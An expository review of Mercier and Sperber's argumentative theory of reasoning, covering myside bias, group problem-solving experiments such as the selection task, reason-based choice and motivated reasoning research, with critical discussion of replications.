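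Ana and Ben each investigated one explanation and left the other to find the problems with it. Mercier and Sperber call this a division of cognitive labour, and argue that it is more efficient than having each person examine every possibility. It works especially well when people know different things, because someone who favours an answer is often in the best position to find the evidence for it. They therefore consider myside bias a useful feature of reasoning rather than a flaw.

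Ana's first argument was weak, but that did little harm. Finding a strong argument takes effort, and an easy one is sometimes enough. When it isn't, the other person's reply shows what a better argument would have to explain. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be lazy as well as biased when they produce reasons, and to improve their arguments once someone objects.

The method depends on several conditions. Ben has to drop the dryer theory when the evidence goes against it. Both of them have to want to find the real cause. A salesman hoping to sell them a new freezer would have had no reason to mention the seal. They also have to disagree at the start. If both had blamed the dryer, they would have given each other more reasons to blame it and might have sold it needlessly.

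People who agree on a goal can still benefit from discussion if they disagree about how to reach it. Mercier and Sperber give the example of twelve Quakers who campaigned against slavery in Britain. Their meetings led them to concentrate on more realistic aims, such as ending the British slave trade, although they all wanted to abolish slavery and might have been expected to push one another towards the most extreme demands. Mercier and Sperber suggest as a possible explanation that the Quakers agreed on the goal but not on the means.

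Someone who thinks alone about a bypass has nobody to raise objections. They accumulate reasons for their first opinion, which may make them more confident without making them more likely to be right. The theory therefore explains one-sided private thinking as the result of using half of a process that normally involves two people. Experiments with groups can test whether the whole process works as well as it should.

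### Old findings in a new light

On this theory, people can fail to look for counterevidence without showing myside bias. In the 2-4-6 task, people who guess that the numbers go up by two usually test sets such as 8-10-12. Mercier and Sperber compare this to looking for your keys in the pocket where you remember leaving them, which is a sensible way to check a belief. They find it more striking that reasoning does so little to correct the approach when it fails. Even when experimenters tell participants to try to refute their own guesses, fewer than one in ten manage it. More people try to refute a guess if they think it came from someone else.

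They explain the selection task in two stages. First, people's attention goes to the cards that the rule makes relevant, as Sperber and his colleagues had argued in 1995. If the rule says that a vowel always has an odd number on its other side, these are the E and the 5. Jonathan Evans had found that people still tend to pick the cards the rule mentions when it says that a vowel *never* has an odd number on its other side. The E and the 5 are then the correct choice, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 5 would break the rule. So the intuition about relevance isn't a preference for evidence that confirms a rule, and whether it leads to the right cards depends on the rule's wording.

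According to Mercier and Sperber, myside bias comes in next, when people start to think about the cards they have already picked. They look for reasons why those cards were right, and rarely ask whether a different card could refute the rule.

If this is correct, people should do better when they want the rule to be false. In 2002 Erica Dawson and colleagues tested this with rules that attributed a good or bad trait to everyone in a group. When participants belonged to the group and the trait was bad, more than half of them chose the correct cards. In every other condition, fewer than 20% did. The result shows that many people who fail the selection task can look for counterexamples if they have a motive. It is weaker evidence about the role of argument, since people may want to reject an insult even if they never expect to discuss it.

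The theory's explanation of belief bias has held up less well. Mercier and Sperber wrote in 2011 that people judge syllogisms more accurately when the conclusion is hard to believe, because they then try to prove it wrong. A 2018 reanalysis by Trippas and colleagues is evidence against this as a general account, though the explanation may still be right for some people or some problems.

### Choosing what is easy to defend

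People have to defend their decisions as well as their opinions. In the late 1980s, researchers including Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky developed the idea of *reason-based choice*: people often choose an option because they can find good reasons for it, whether or not it is the best one. Mercier and Sperber explain this by proposing that reasoning evolved to prepare people for argument. If so, someone with only a weak intuition about what to choose should end up with the option that is easiest to defend.

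Good decisions are usually easy to defend, so only cases in which the better decision is harder to defend can distinguish this theory from the traditional one. The psychologist Christopher Hsee devised such a case with two chocolates. One was worth 50 cents and shaped like a heart, while the other was four times as big, worth two dollars and shaped like a cockroach. When people had to choose, 68% took the cockroach, although 54% of people thought they would enjoy the heart more. It is easier to justify wanting more chocolate than being put off by its shape.

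The *attraction effect* is a more systematic example. In an experiment Simonson published in 1989, people chose between beer A, which was cheap, and beer B, which was better but cost more. Both were popular. Other participants could also choose beer C, which cost more than B and was no better. On standard models of rational choice, adding C should not make anyone more likely to choose B, but it did. When C is available, people can justify choosing B by saying that it is just as good as C and costs less.

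Simonson also tested this explanation. The effect was stronger when people had to justify their choice, people thought choosing B would be easier to justify, and those who chose it gave more elaborate explanations. Their choices also fitted less well with the preferences they had stated beforehand. In other experiments, people who knew the products well, or had more detailed descriptions of them, were less prone to the effect. Mercier and Sperber would expect this, because such people have stronger intuitions to rely on.

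Tversky and Shafir tested the *disjunction effect* with a gamble that had a 50% chance of winning $200 and a 50% chance of losing $100, for an average gain of $50. They asked 98 people to imagine that they had just played it once and could play again. When people imagined they had won the first gamble, 69% accepted the second, and when they imagined they had lost, 59% did. When they didn't know the result, only 36% accepted.

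This violates Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*: if you would make the same choice whether or not something has happened, you should also make it when you don't know. Tversky and Shafir explained this by people's reasons for playing again. Winners could tell themselves that they were risking only part of their winnings, and losers could tell themselves that they had a chance to recover their loss. People who didn't know whether they had won had neither reason. When the researchers changed the problem so that the same reason applied after a win and after a loss, people made the same choices whether or not they knew the outcome.

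The gamble is an unreliable example. In 2021 Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment online as part of a study with 890 people and did not reproduce the original results. They did confirm the effect in Tversky and Shafir's other problem, in which people can pay to put off a decision about a holiday until they know the result of an exam. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, lists the outcome as mixed.

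Reasons may also explain the *sunk-cost fallacy*, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already spent on it. Someone who has paid $80 for a concert ticket may drive through a snowstorm to use it, even if they would have stayed home with a free ticket. The $80 is gone whether or not they go. Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton argued in 1999 that people make this mistake because they apply a familiar rule, "do not waste", where it doesn't fit. They noted that young children seem less prone to the fallacy than adults, and that there was no good evidence of it in other animals. If reasoning mainly corrected errors of intuition, one would expect adults to be less prone to the fallacy than children or other animals.

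Later research complicated the claim about animals, because pigeons also persisted too long when they had no signal to give up. Mercier and Sperber reply that people commit the sunk-cost fallacy even when the experimenter has made the situation clear. Other experiments support their explanation more directly. People are less likely to commit the fallacy when they have an excuse for the waste, and more likely to when a change of course is hard to justify.

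Mercier and Sperber later listed four tests for whether a mistake comes from reason-based choice. Such a mistake should become more common when people have to account for their decisions, and less common when a second task leaves them less able to reason. Other animals should not make it. People's justifications should match their choices and sound fairly convincing to others. Simonson's results meet the first test for the attraction effect. The animal evidence in the 2011 article concerns only sunk costs, so it cannot show whether animals are also immune to the attraction effect.

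### From argument to justification

Mercier and Sperber revised the theory in their 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*. The title refers to two puzzles: why only humans evolved reason if it is so useful, and why it leads to so many mistakes if it is so powerful. They answer that reason is a specialised ability that serves the needs of an unusually cooperative and talkative species.

The main change was to give reason a second function, justifying oneself. People choose whom to cooperate with partly by reputation, but actions can often be interpreted in several ways. A colleague who misses a deadline may be lazy or may have been looking after a sick child. Giving the reason lets the colleague protect their reputation and lets others judge the excuse. Times Higher Education's review, *The Enigma of Reason*, explains that people who give reasons also commit themselves to those reasons. The colleague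 will find it hard to complain the next time somebody else is late because of a sick child.

An experiment that Mercier and Sperber had already cited in 2011 fits this second function well. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno let participants assign themselves a short, enjoyable task and leave a long, hard one to somebody else, or have a computer decide at random. Participants who gave themselves the easy task rated their choice as fairer than the people left with the hard task did. The difference disappeared when participants had to judge while busy with another mental task. They seem to have needed time to think in order to excuse themselves.

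Mercier and Sperber began to call the theory *interactionist* because it now covered more than argument. They do not sharply separate justification from persuasion, since a reason that justifies a decision can also persuade someone else to make the same one. Either function would lead people to favour their own side. Justification makes it easier to explain why people look for reasons after they have acted, when there may be nobody to persuade. It also gives the theory another explanation for bias in people who are thinking alone, which makes that bias less useful as a test of the theory.

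In 2011 the theory described reasoning as the conscious use of intuitions about arguments. Its most recent statement goes further in treating reasoning as intuitive. *Reasoning and Argumentation* (Mercier, 2025), an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls reasoning itself "another System 1 mechanism", which finds and evaluates reasons quickly, with little effort and largely unconsciously. This seems to conflict with the earlier claim that strong reasons are hard to find. Both claims can be true if only the first reasons that come to mind are effortless, and people need someone else's objections to find stronger ones.

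## Do people reason better when they argue with one another?

The argumentative theory predicts that people who fail a logic puzzle alone will often solve it after discussing it with others who disagree. Psychologists have tested this most often with the abstract version of the selection task, the card puzzle that only about one person in ten solves alone.

### The selection task in groups

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the abstract task to 143 American undergraduates. Thirty-two worked alone, and the rest worked in 20 groups of five or six. Ten groups discussed the problem from the start, and in the other ten each member answered alone first.

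Three of the 32 students who worked alone (9%) chose the correct cards. Seven of the ten groups that went straight into discussion got it right, as did eight of the ten whose members had answered alone first. Later papers give the success rate for groups as 70%, 80% or 75%, depending on whether they count the first kind of group, the second kind, or all 20. With so few groups, the true rate could easily be 55% or 90%.

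Later experiments found smaller but still large gains. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite one in which 9% of individuals and 50% of groups succeeded, and one in Japan in which 20% of individuals and 63% of groups did.

Few people expect discussion to help this much. In Mercier, Trouche and colleagues' *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, participants in six studies tried the selection task and estimated how well individuals and groups would do. Levy (2017) reports in *Due deference to denialism* that the participants included experienced managers and psychologists who study reasoning. The psychologists knew how badly individuals do, but they also greatly underestimated the benefit of discussion.

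### When one member sees the answer

Researchers say that *truth wins* if a group adopts the correct answer whenever at least one member has it. They expect this with *intellective* problems, whose answers people can prove to one another. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis added that the other members must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and that the member who finds it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

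If truth always wins, and a group succeeds only when it contains someone who could have solved the problem alone, its chance of success is

P(group succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here *p* is the success rate of individuals and *n* is the size of the group. With p = 9%, about 38% of groups of five should succeed, and 43% of groups of six. Moshman and Geil's groups did far better. Part of the gap could be luck, since the 9% comes from only 32 people. If the true rate were 20%, the prediction would rise to about 70%. But the rate for individuals was near 10% in many other experiments, so some of the groups probably solved a problem that none of their members could have solved alone.

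When a group does better than its best member, psychologists call it an *assembly bonus*. Suppose three people discuss the earlier cards, E, C, 5 and 4, and the rule about vowels and odd numbers. One person wants to turn over only the E, another the E and the 5, and a third the E, the 5 and the 4. All three are wrong. But the first can explain that nothing behind the 5 could break the rule, and the third can explain that a vowel behind the 4 would. If the group accepts both points, it chooses the E and the 4, which is correct.

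In a 2006 study by Laughlin and his colleagues, people solved a code-breaking puzzle by proposing sums to work out which letter stood for which digit. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working separately. Groups don't have this advantage on every problem with a demonstrably correct answer. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead asked people to discover a hidden rule. Groups of four found correct hypotheses only about as well as the second-best of four individuals, though they matched the best individual at avoiding hypotheses that didn't fit the evidence.

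### Is it the arguments?

Groups might succeed for reasons that have little to do with argument. In 1999 Mike Oaksford and colleagues suggested that members may copy whoever seems cleverest, or that people try harder around others.

Mercier and Sperber reply that transcripts of the discussions show little copying. Most participants gave up their first answer only after someone had convinced them it was wrong. Copying also can't explain how a group succeeds when nobody starts with the right answer. As for effort, decades of research have found that groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would allow, and paying people who work alone does not reliably improve their answers to the selection task.

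Confidence is a more serious alternative explanation, because people who are right also tend to be surer of themselves. In 1997 Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of these pairs chose the wrong answer.

In 2014 Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether arguments change people's minds without any sign of the speaker's confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each student then read a printed justification by an earlier participant, with nothing to show how sure the writer had been. Students who were wrong and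 read an argument for the correct answer switched to it in 18 of 40 cases. Those who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer switched in none of 35 cases.

The next experiment used this problem:

Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of 166 people online who gave this wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading a single argument for the right one, and nearly all of those who switched could then explain it correctly. The more confident half were no harder to persuade than the rest (42% of them switched, against 36%). When Trouche and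 colleagues altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it misled only one of 26 people who had answered correctly. So the participants were responding to the argument's logic, not just its wording.

Still, most of those who were wrong stuck to their answer after reading the argument. Face-to-face discussion did better, perhaps because people can respond to one another's doubts. When 87 Swiss students tried the same problem, 22% solved it alone, and 14 of their 22 groups solved it together. All 11 groups with at least one member who had been right at the start reached the correct answer, even though in four of them somebody who was wrong had been more confident than anyone who was right. In the other three successful groups, every member had started out wrong. Trouche and colleagues left out one further group, which had a member with the right answer but objected that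 a widower may be neither "married" nor "not married".

They also tested 151 French ten-year-olds on three arithmetic problems. On two of the problems, a child who knew the answer persuaded the group in 14 of 15 cases. In the third, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because they count the repurchase as a €10 loss. On this problem, the correct answer prevailed in only 8 of 13 groups, and confidence seemed to matter much more. Trouche and colleagues suspect that children who could calculate the right answer couldn't explain why €10 was wrong.

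The children seem to have understood the arguments they accepted. Those whose group included someone with the right answer later solved 44% to 63% of similar problems on their own, depending on the problem. Children who had heard the experimenter explain the solution to the whole class solved 55% to 57%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

These experiments show that arguments can produce the improvement, but not that argument is necessary. In Maciejovsky and Budescu's *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), people learned to solve the selection task as well in competitive auctions as in ordinary discussion groups. The researchers attributed this to feedback from winning or losing money and the information that participants revealed by bidding. In another market experiment, *Teams Make You Smarter*, teams learned the solution faster than individual traders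 and needed less specific feedback. People can therefore learn from one another's behaviour as well as their reasons, although an auction that pays for correct answers provides a signal that people in a conversation usually lack.

### Outside Western universities

Most of the early participants were students in Europe and North America, where schools often encourage debate. If the benefits of discussion depended on that training, they would be poor evidence for a theory about how reasoning evolved in humans. Castelain, Girotto and colleagues therefore tested indigenous Maya in Guatemala (*Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*) and found that discussion helped them too. Alone, the participants showed myside bias, but arguments for a correct answer convinced them more easily than arguments for a wrong one. Together with the Japanese results, this makes it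 unlikely that the effect depends on Western schooling, though a few populations can't establish that it is universal.

Massolo and colleagues tested whether discussion reduces belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. They gave 239 students in Argentina eight syllogisms, four valid and four invalid. About half of the students worked alone, and the rest worked in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. On average, individuals got 5.7 right and groups got 6.1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of argument.

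| Argument | Alone | In groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, believable conclusion | 84% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 53% | 69% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 88% | 91% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 61% | 50% |

Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments but worse on invalid ones with believable conclusions, where belief bias most often misleads people. Individuals accepted arguments with believable conclusions about 29 percentage points more often than other arguments, and for groups the gap was about 34 points. These figures don't support Massolo and colleagues' conclusion that discussion slightly reduced the bias. Even the small overall gain is less certain than it looks, because the analysis counted every member of a group as a separate result although each group gave only one answer.

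Their explanation of the failure fits the argumentative theory well. People who believe a conclusion look for a way to make the argument work, and several people looking together are more likely to find one. Since everyone in the group believes the conclusion, nobody has much reason to object.

### When everyone starts on the same side

Like-minded people who discuss a subject often end up with more extreme opinions, an effect called *group polarisation*. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie invited people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one of the cities. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and private opinions within each group became more alike.

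It isn't always irrational for people who agree to become more confident after talking to one another. Suppose two possibilities look equally likely, and three people each have an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds in favour of the first. Their combined evidence makes the odds 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, so all three should become more confident. But if they have all read the same article, the odds are still 2 to 1, however often they repeat it to one another. Levy attributes polarisation to group members examining arguments against their shared view more strictly than arguments for it. He argues that the risk is much lower in groups whose members disagree at the start.

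Groups can also fail because their members don't mention what only they know. For example, three friends are choosing between two flats. All three know the same three advantages of the first flat. The second has six, but each friend knows only two, with no overlap. Each friend sees three advantages against two and prefers the first flat, although together they know enough to see that the second is better. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 studies and found that groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew. The groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the information was divided this way than when every member had all of it.

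In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed found the best candidate more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. This is good evidence for the argumentative theory's claim that discussion works best between people who disagree but want the same result.

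### Questions nobody can settle with a proof

Laughlin placed *judgmental* problems, such as questions of taste or value, at the opposite extreme from intellective ones. Judgmental problems have no answer that one person can prove to another, and groups usually decide them by majority.

In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi tested whether this boundary depends on an argument's subject as well as its logic. One experiment used syllogisms about ordinary facts, and the other used syllogisms of the same logical forms about abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020. In the abortion experiment, 111 students judged 67% of the arguments correctly alone and 77% in groups. Massolo and Traversi report that "truth wins" best described how groups judged the factual arguments, while majority rule best described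 how they judged the arguments about abortion.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds. When only one member of a group started out right on the factual arguments, the group reached the correct answer just 27% of the time. "Truth wins" fitted the results mainly because most groups already had several members who were right. It seems much harder for a lone student to show the others that a syllogism is invalid than to show them the answer to the problem about Paul and Linda.

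News stories are even less like logic puzzles, because usually nobody in the room can prove that one is false. In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) had 111 Italian students rate two true and two false stories, one of which falsely claimed that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer. The students then reconsidered two of the stories alone in writing, and discussed the other two in groups of three for up to six minutes. Ratings were scored from 1 to 6, where 6 was the most accurate rating. The average for false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion and from 3.88 to 4.08 after writing alone, but the increase after writing was not statistically significant.

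The students did more than move towards the group's average. Of the 45 students whose partners had been more accurate about a false story, 30 improved, but of the 44 whose partners had been less accurate, only 16 got worse and 11 improved. In four groups, every member believed the false story before discussing it, yet 5 of the 12 members ended up rejecting it. Polarisation would have strengthened their belief instead, but four groups are too few to show that polarisation is rare.

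Discussion may have made the students more suspicious rather than better at telling true stories from false ones, since their ratings of true stories fell slightly. Carbone and colleagues suggest that even a weak argument can raise doubts about a story, whereas confirming one requires facts the students didn't have. The advantage of discussion over writing was also only just significant (p = 0.047), and the study used four stories and had no analysis plan published in advance.

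It is easier to find out who was right in medicine. In 2015 Wolf Hautz and colleagues asked medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients with breathing difficulties. Students working alone were right 50% of the time and pairs 68%. If two students had made their mistakes independently and always chosen the correct diagnosis when either of them had it, pairs would have been right 75% of the time. Pairs therefore probably rejected some correct diagnoses that one student had reached, as one would expect when a student can give good reasons for a diagnosis but can't prove it.

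Forecasters can't prove their answers either until the event happens. In a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned people to predict political and economic events alone or in online teams. They reported in 2014 that the teams were more accurate. Team members could share news as well as arguments, so this result supports working together more clearly than debate. It also comes from a setting where everyone wanted to be accurate and regularly learned how well they had done.

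Political discussion rarely has these advantages. People often talk mainly to those who agree with them, they may want different outcomes, and many political questions turn partly on values. Moshman, who found the original improvement on the selection task, writes in a later chapter that groups can also be less rational than their members, depending on their size, their circumstances and how well they function. Levy argues that science gets better results because its institutions create the right conditions. Anonymous reviewers can criticise a senior colleague without fear of reprisal, and scientists who overturn an accepted finding gain more prestige than those who confirm one.

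## Are people moved by good arguments or by what they already believe?

Discussion can help a group only if the members who are wrong can recognise a good argument. The argumentative theory therefore predicts that people judge other people's arguments more carefully than they produce their own. The two are hard to compare fairly because the arguments people hear usually differ from the ones they make. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by tricking people into judging their own arguments.

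### Meeting your own argument

Trouche and colleagues gave 237 Americans five logic problems online. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice. They then saw the problems again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer the participant hadn't given, and the "other participant's" answer and argument were the participant's own.

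When the researchers revealed that the argument presented as a stranger's was the participant's own, 53% of participants said they had noticed. Of the rest, who had apparently believed they were judging a stranger's argument, 56% had rejected their own. This group rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers.

A second experiment measured how critical 174 participants were while writing their arguments. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could revise the answer while writing. On the problem later used for the trick, only 14% changed their answer, and participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Later, the people who didn't notice the trick rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers. Practice doesn't explain the improvement, because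 average scores had stayed at 2.9 out of 5 when participants saw the problems again to write their arguments.

The results depend on the people who missed the trick, and those who had answered correctly were more likely to notice it. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the people who missed it weren't paying much attention. Also, participants who had argued for a wrong answer always saw the right answer presented as theirs, so some may have recognised it as right without finding any flaw in the argument against it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people are uncritical when they write arguments than that they are good at judging them. Even when participants thought their own bad arguments were someone else's, they accepted about a third of them.

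### Wanting a claim to be false

Trouche and colleagues think it matters most whether people agree with an argument's conclusion, and people nearly always agree with the conclusions of their own arguments. If so, people should also be more careful when they dislike a claim. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan had tested this with the four-card problem in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002).

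In the first study, 44 students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire on "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The questions were designed to give nearly everyone a clearly high or clearly low score. Some students then tested the claim that all the high-lability men in a sample of monks and rabbis had died early, while others tested the same claim about the low-lability men. Four cards represented four of these men, and the students chose two to turn over. The right pair was chosen by 46% of students when the claim was about their own type, but by only 10% when it was about the other type, which is worse than the 17% expected from guessing.

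The second study used stereotypes about groups. Of the students whose own group was insulted, 52% solved the task, compared with 16% of the rest. In both studies, nearly all the students turned over the card for a member of the group, but the threatened students were more likely to also turn over the other card that could refute the claim.

According to Dawson and colleagues, people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't. People can usually find some evidence for a claim and some objection to it, so they tend to reach the answer they want either way.

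The stereotype study leaves some doubt about whether dislike was the cause. People also do somewhat better on the selection task when they already suspect that a rule is false, even if they have no stake in it, and members of a group may know more exceptions to an insulting stereotype about it. This objection applies less to the lability study, because the students probably had no prior view about lability and early death.

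People can find flaws when they want to, but someone who checks only unwelcome claims will hold on to welcome ones that are false. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*. In an influential review, Kunda (1990) defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of the reasoning.

### Strong and weak arguments

In 2011, Mercier and Sperber argued that people accept good arguments for unwelcome conclusions, relying mainly on persuasion research by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman asked students to consider a proposal they disliked, a compulsory exam before graduation. Some students heard that the exam might begin the next year, and others that it was ten years away. They then heard strong or weak arguments for it from an expert or inexpert source. Students who might have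 to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source's expertise.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. The quality of the arguments had more effect on people who had a reason to care about the product, and the endorsers' fame had more effect on those who didn't.

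In a commentary on the 2011 article, James Uleman, Laura Kressel and SoYon Rim called the argument from this research "completely circular", because Petty and Cacioppo had chosen their strong and weak arguments by testing them on people beforehand, so it was no surprise that people found the strong ones more convincing. Mercier and Sperber replied that the difference was real and that the tests only confirmed the researchers' judgement. One strong argument for the exam was that graduates of universities that had it earned higher starting salaries, while a weak one was that not having it broke with a tradition from the ancient Greeks.

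The reply works for these examples, but it relies on the reader's intuitions about arguments, which are themselves in dispute. A better answer is that testing the arguments beforehand can't explain why their quality mattered more to students who would have to take the exam. Logic problems avoid the difficulty altogether, because logic determines which answers are right.

Another commentator, Christopher Wolfe, argued that people judge arguments badly. In one set of experiments, 37% of students failed to reject arguments that gave no support for their claims. In another, people agreed more with a claim when it came with an absurd reason. One example was that Paul should walk to the store because exercise can lead to immortality. Mercier and Sperber answered that bad reasons lose most of their power when more is at stake. However, when an issue touches people's lasting values, those who care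 more about it are harder to persuade, even with good arguments.

Trust in the speaker could also distort people's judgement. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect trust to affect how much effort listeners make, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. In an experiment with arguments of equal strength, people's ratings did not seem to depend on whether they trusted the source. Mercier and Sperber point out that experts find a mathematical proof just as convincing when it comes from a scoundrel. But a proof contains everything needed to check it, whereas most everyday arguments include facts that listeners have to take on trust.

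### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The best-known evidence that people don't judge arguments fairly comes from an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They selected 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't, along with criticisms of both. Each side rated the study that supported its own view as better conducted and more convincing, which Lord and colleagues called *biased assimilation*. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more hostile.

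In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the procedure online with 118 people as part of a larger experiment. The table shows how convincing each side found the two studies, with positive numbers meaning convincing and negative ones unconvincing.

| Invented study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
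| Found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Found no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Biased assimilation is therefore a solid finding. Guess and Coppock dispute only the further claim that the evidence drove the two sides apart. Everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of the evidence. The students also estimated how much their own opinions had changed. Several researchers have since measured opinions before and after the reading, and none found the two sides moving apart.

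In their larger experiment, Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people read for and against deterrence. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. The 1979 results also hint at this, since students on both sides reported moving towards a study's result before they had seen the details and criticisms.

Other research also suggests that evidence rarely backfires. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence only occasionally makes moderate views more extreme. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, ran 20 survey experiments on political persuasion. People with different starting views tended to move slightly toward the information they were given, and the change lasted for some time. So people can call a study poor because they dislike its result and still give it some weight.

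### Medical tests and political numbers

Motivated reasoning also occurs outside politics. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly for an enzyme deficiency that could lead to disease. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The students who got bad news took longer to accept the result, were more likely to repeat the test and rated it as less accurate.

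The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued that better reasoners are more prone to this. In a study of political beliefs, Kahan (2013) found that the people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were the most likely to show ideologically motivated reasoning. He suggests that such reasoning helps people hold beliefs that show loyalty to their group, and that better reasoners do this more effectively.

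Kahan and colleagues then tested the idea with numbers in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, an experiment with 1,111 Americans. In one version, participants judged whether a skin cream worked. Of the people who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. People did better without the cream, because 84% of non-users improved, compared with 75% of users. This is easy to miss because 223 is the largest number. As one would expect, participants who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right.

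In another version, the same figures described cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and participants had to say whether crime had risen or fallen. Strong numerical skills helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics, so liberals and conservatives with strong skills disagreed more than those with weak skills.

Two later studies did not reproduce this result. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues published a larger replication, with an analysis plan registered in advance, and did not find that numerical ability made political bias worse. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reached the same conclusion with a large representative sample of Americans. People still tended to favour answers that suited their politics, but those who were good with numbers did so no more than anyone else. The evidence that political bias exists is therefore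 much stronger than the evidence that numerical skill increases it.

### When distrust is reasonable

Rating unwelcome evidence as poor can be sensible. If the bathroom scales show that you have lost 20 kilos overnight, you should doubt the scales, and the same logic applies to studies.

Suppose Ann is 90% sure that coffee before bed keeps people awake, while Bill thinks the chance is only 10%. Both expect 60% of studies on such questions to be sound. A sound study always finds the truth, and an unsound one is no better than tossing a coin. A new study reports that coffee makes no difference. By Bayes' rule,

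P(sound | no difference) = P(no difference | sound) × P(sound) / P(no difference)

For Ann, this is 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 23%. For Bill, it is 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 73%. They disagree sharply about the quality of the study, as the two sides did about the death penalty, and neither has made a mistake. Both should still move towards the study's conclusion. Ann's confidence that coffee keeps people awake falls from 90% to 69%, and Bill's falls from 10% to 3%. If a second study of the same kind then finds the opposite, Ann and Bill return to their original levels of confidence.

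In this example, mixed evidence should not push Ann and Bill further apart. Under Bayes' rule, people would rate evidence in a biased way but still move their beliefs in the direction it points. Weber and Johnson similarly suggest in *Query theory* that inferences which look biased mostly reflect reasonable prior beliefs. This could also explain the results of Ditto and Lopez's experiment. Most students are healthy, so a test result that indicates illness is more likely to be wrong, and the test is worth repeating.

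To show bias, an experiment has to separate what people want to be true from what they expect to be true. In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler did this by asking people factual questions on political topics. They answered each with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Then they received a message saying the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and they had to judge which.

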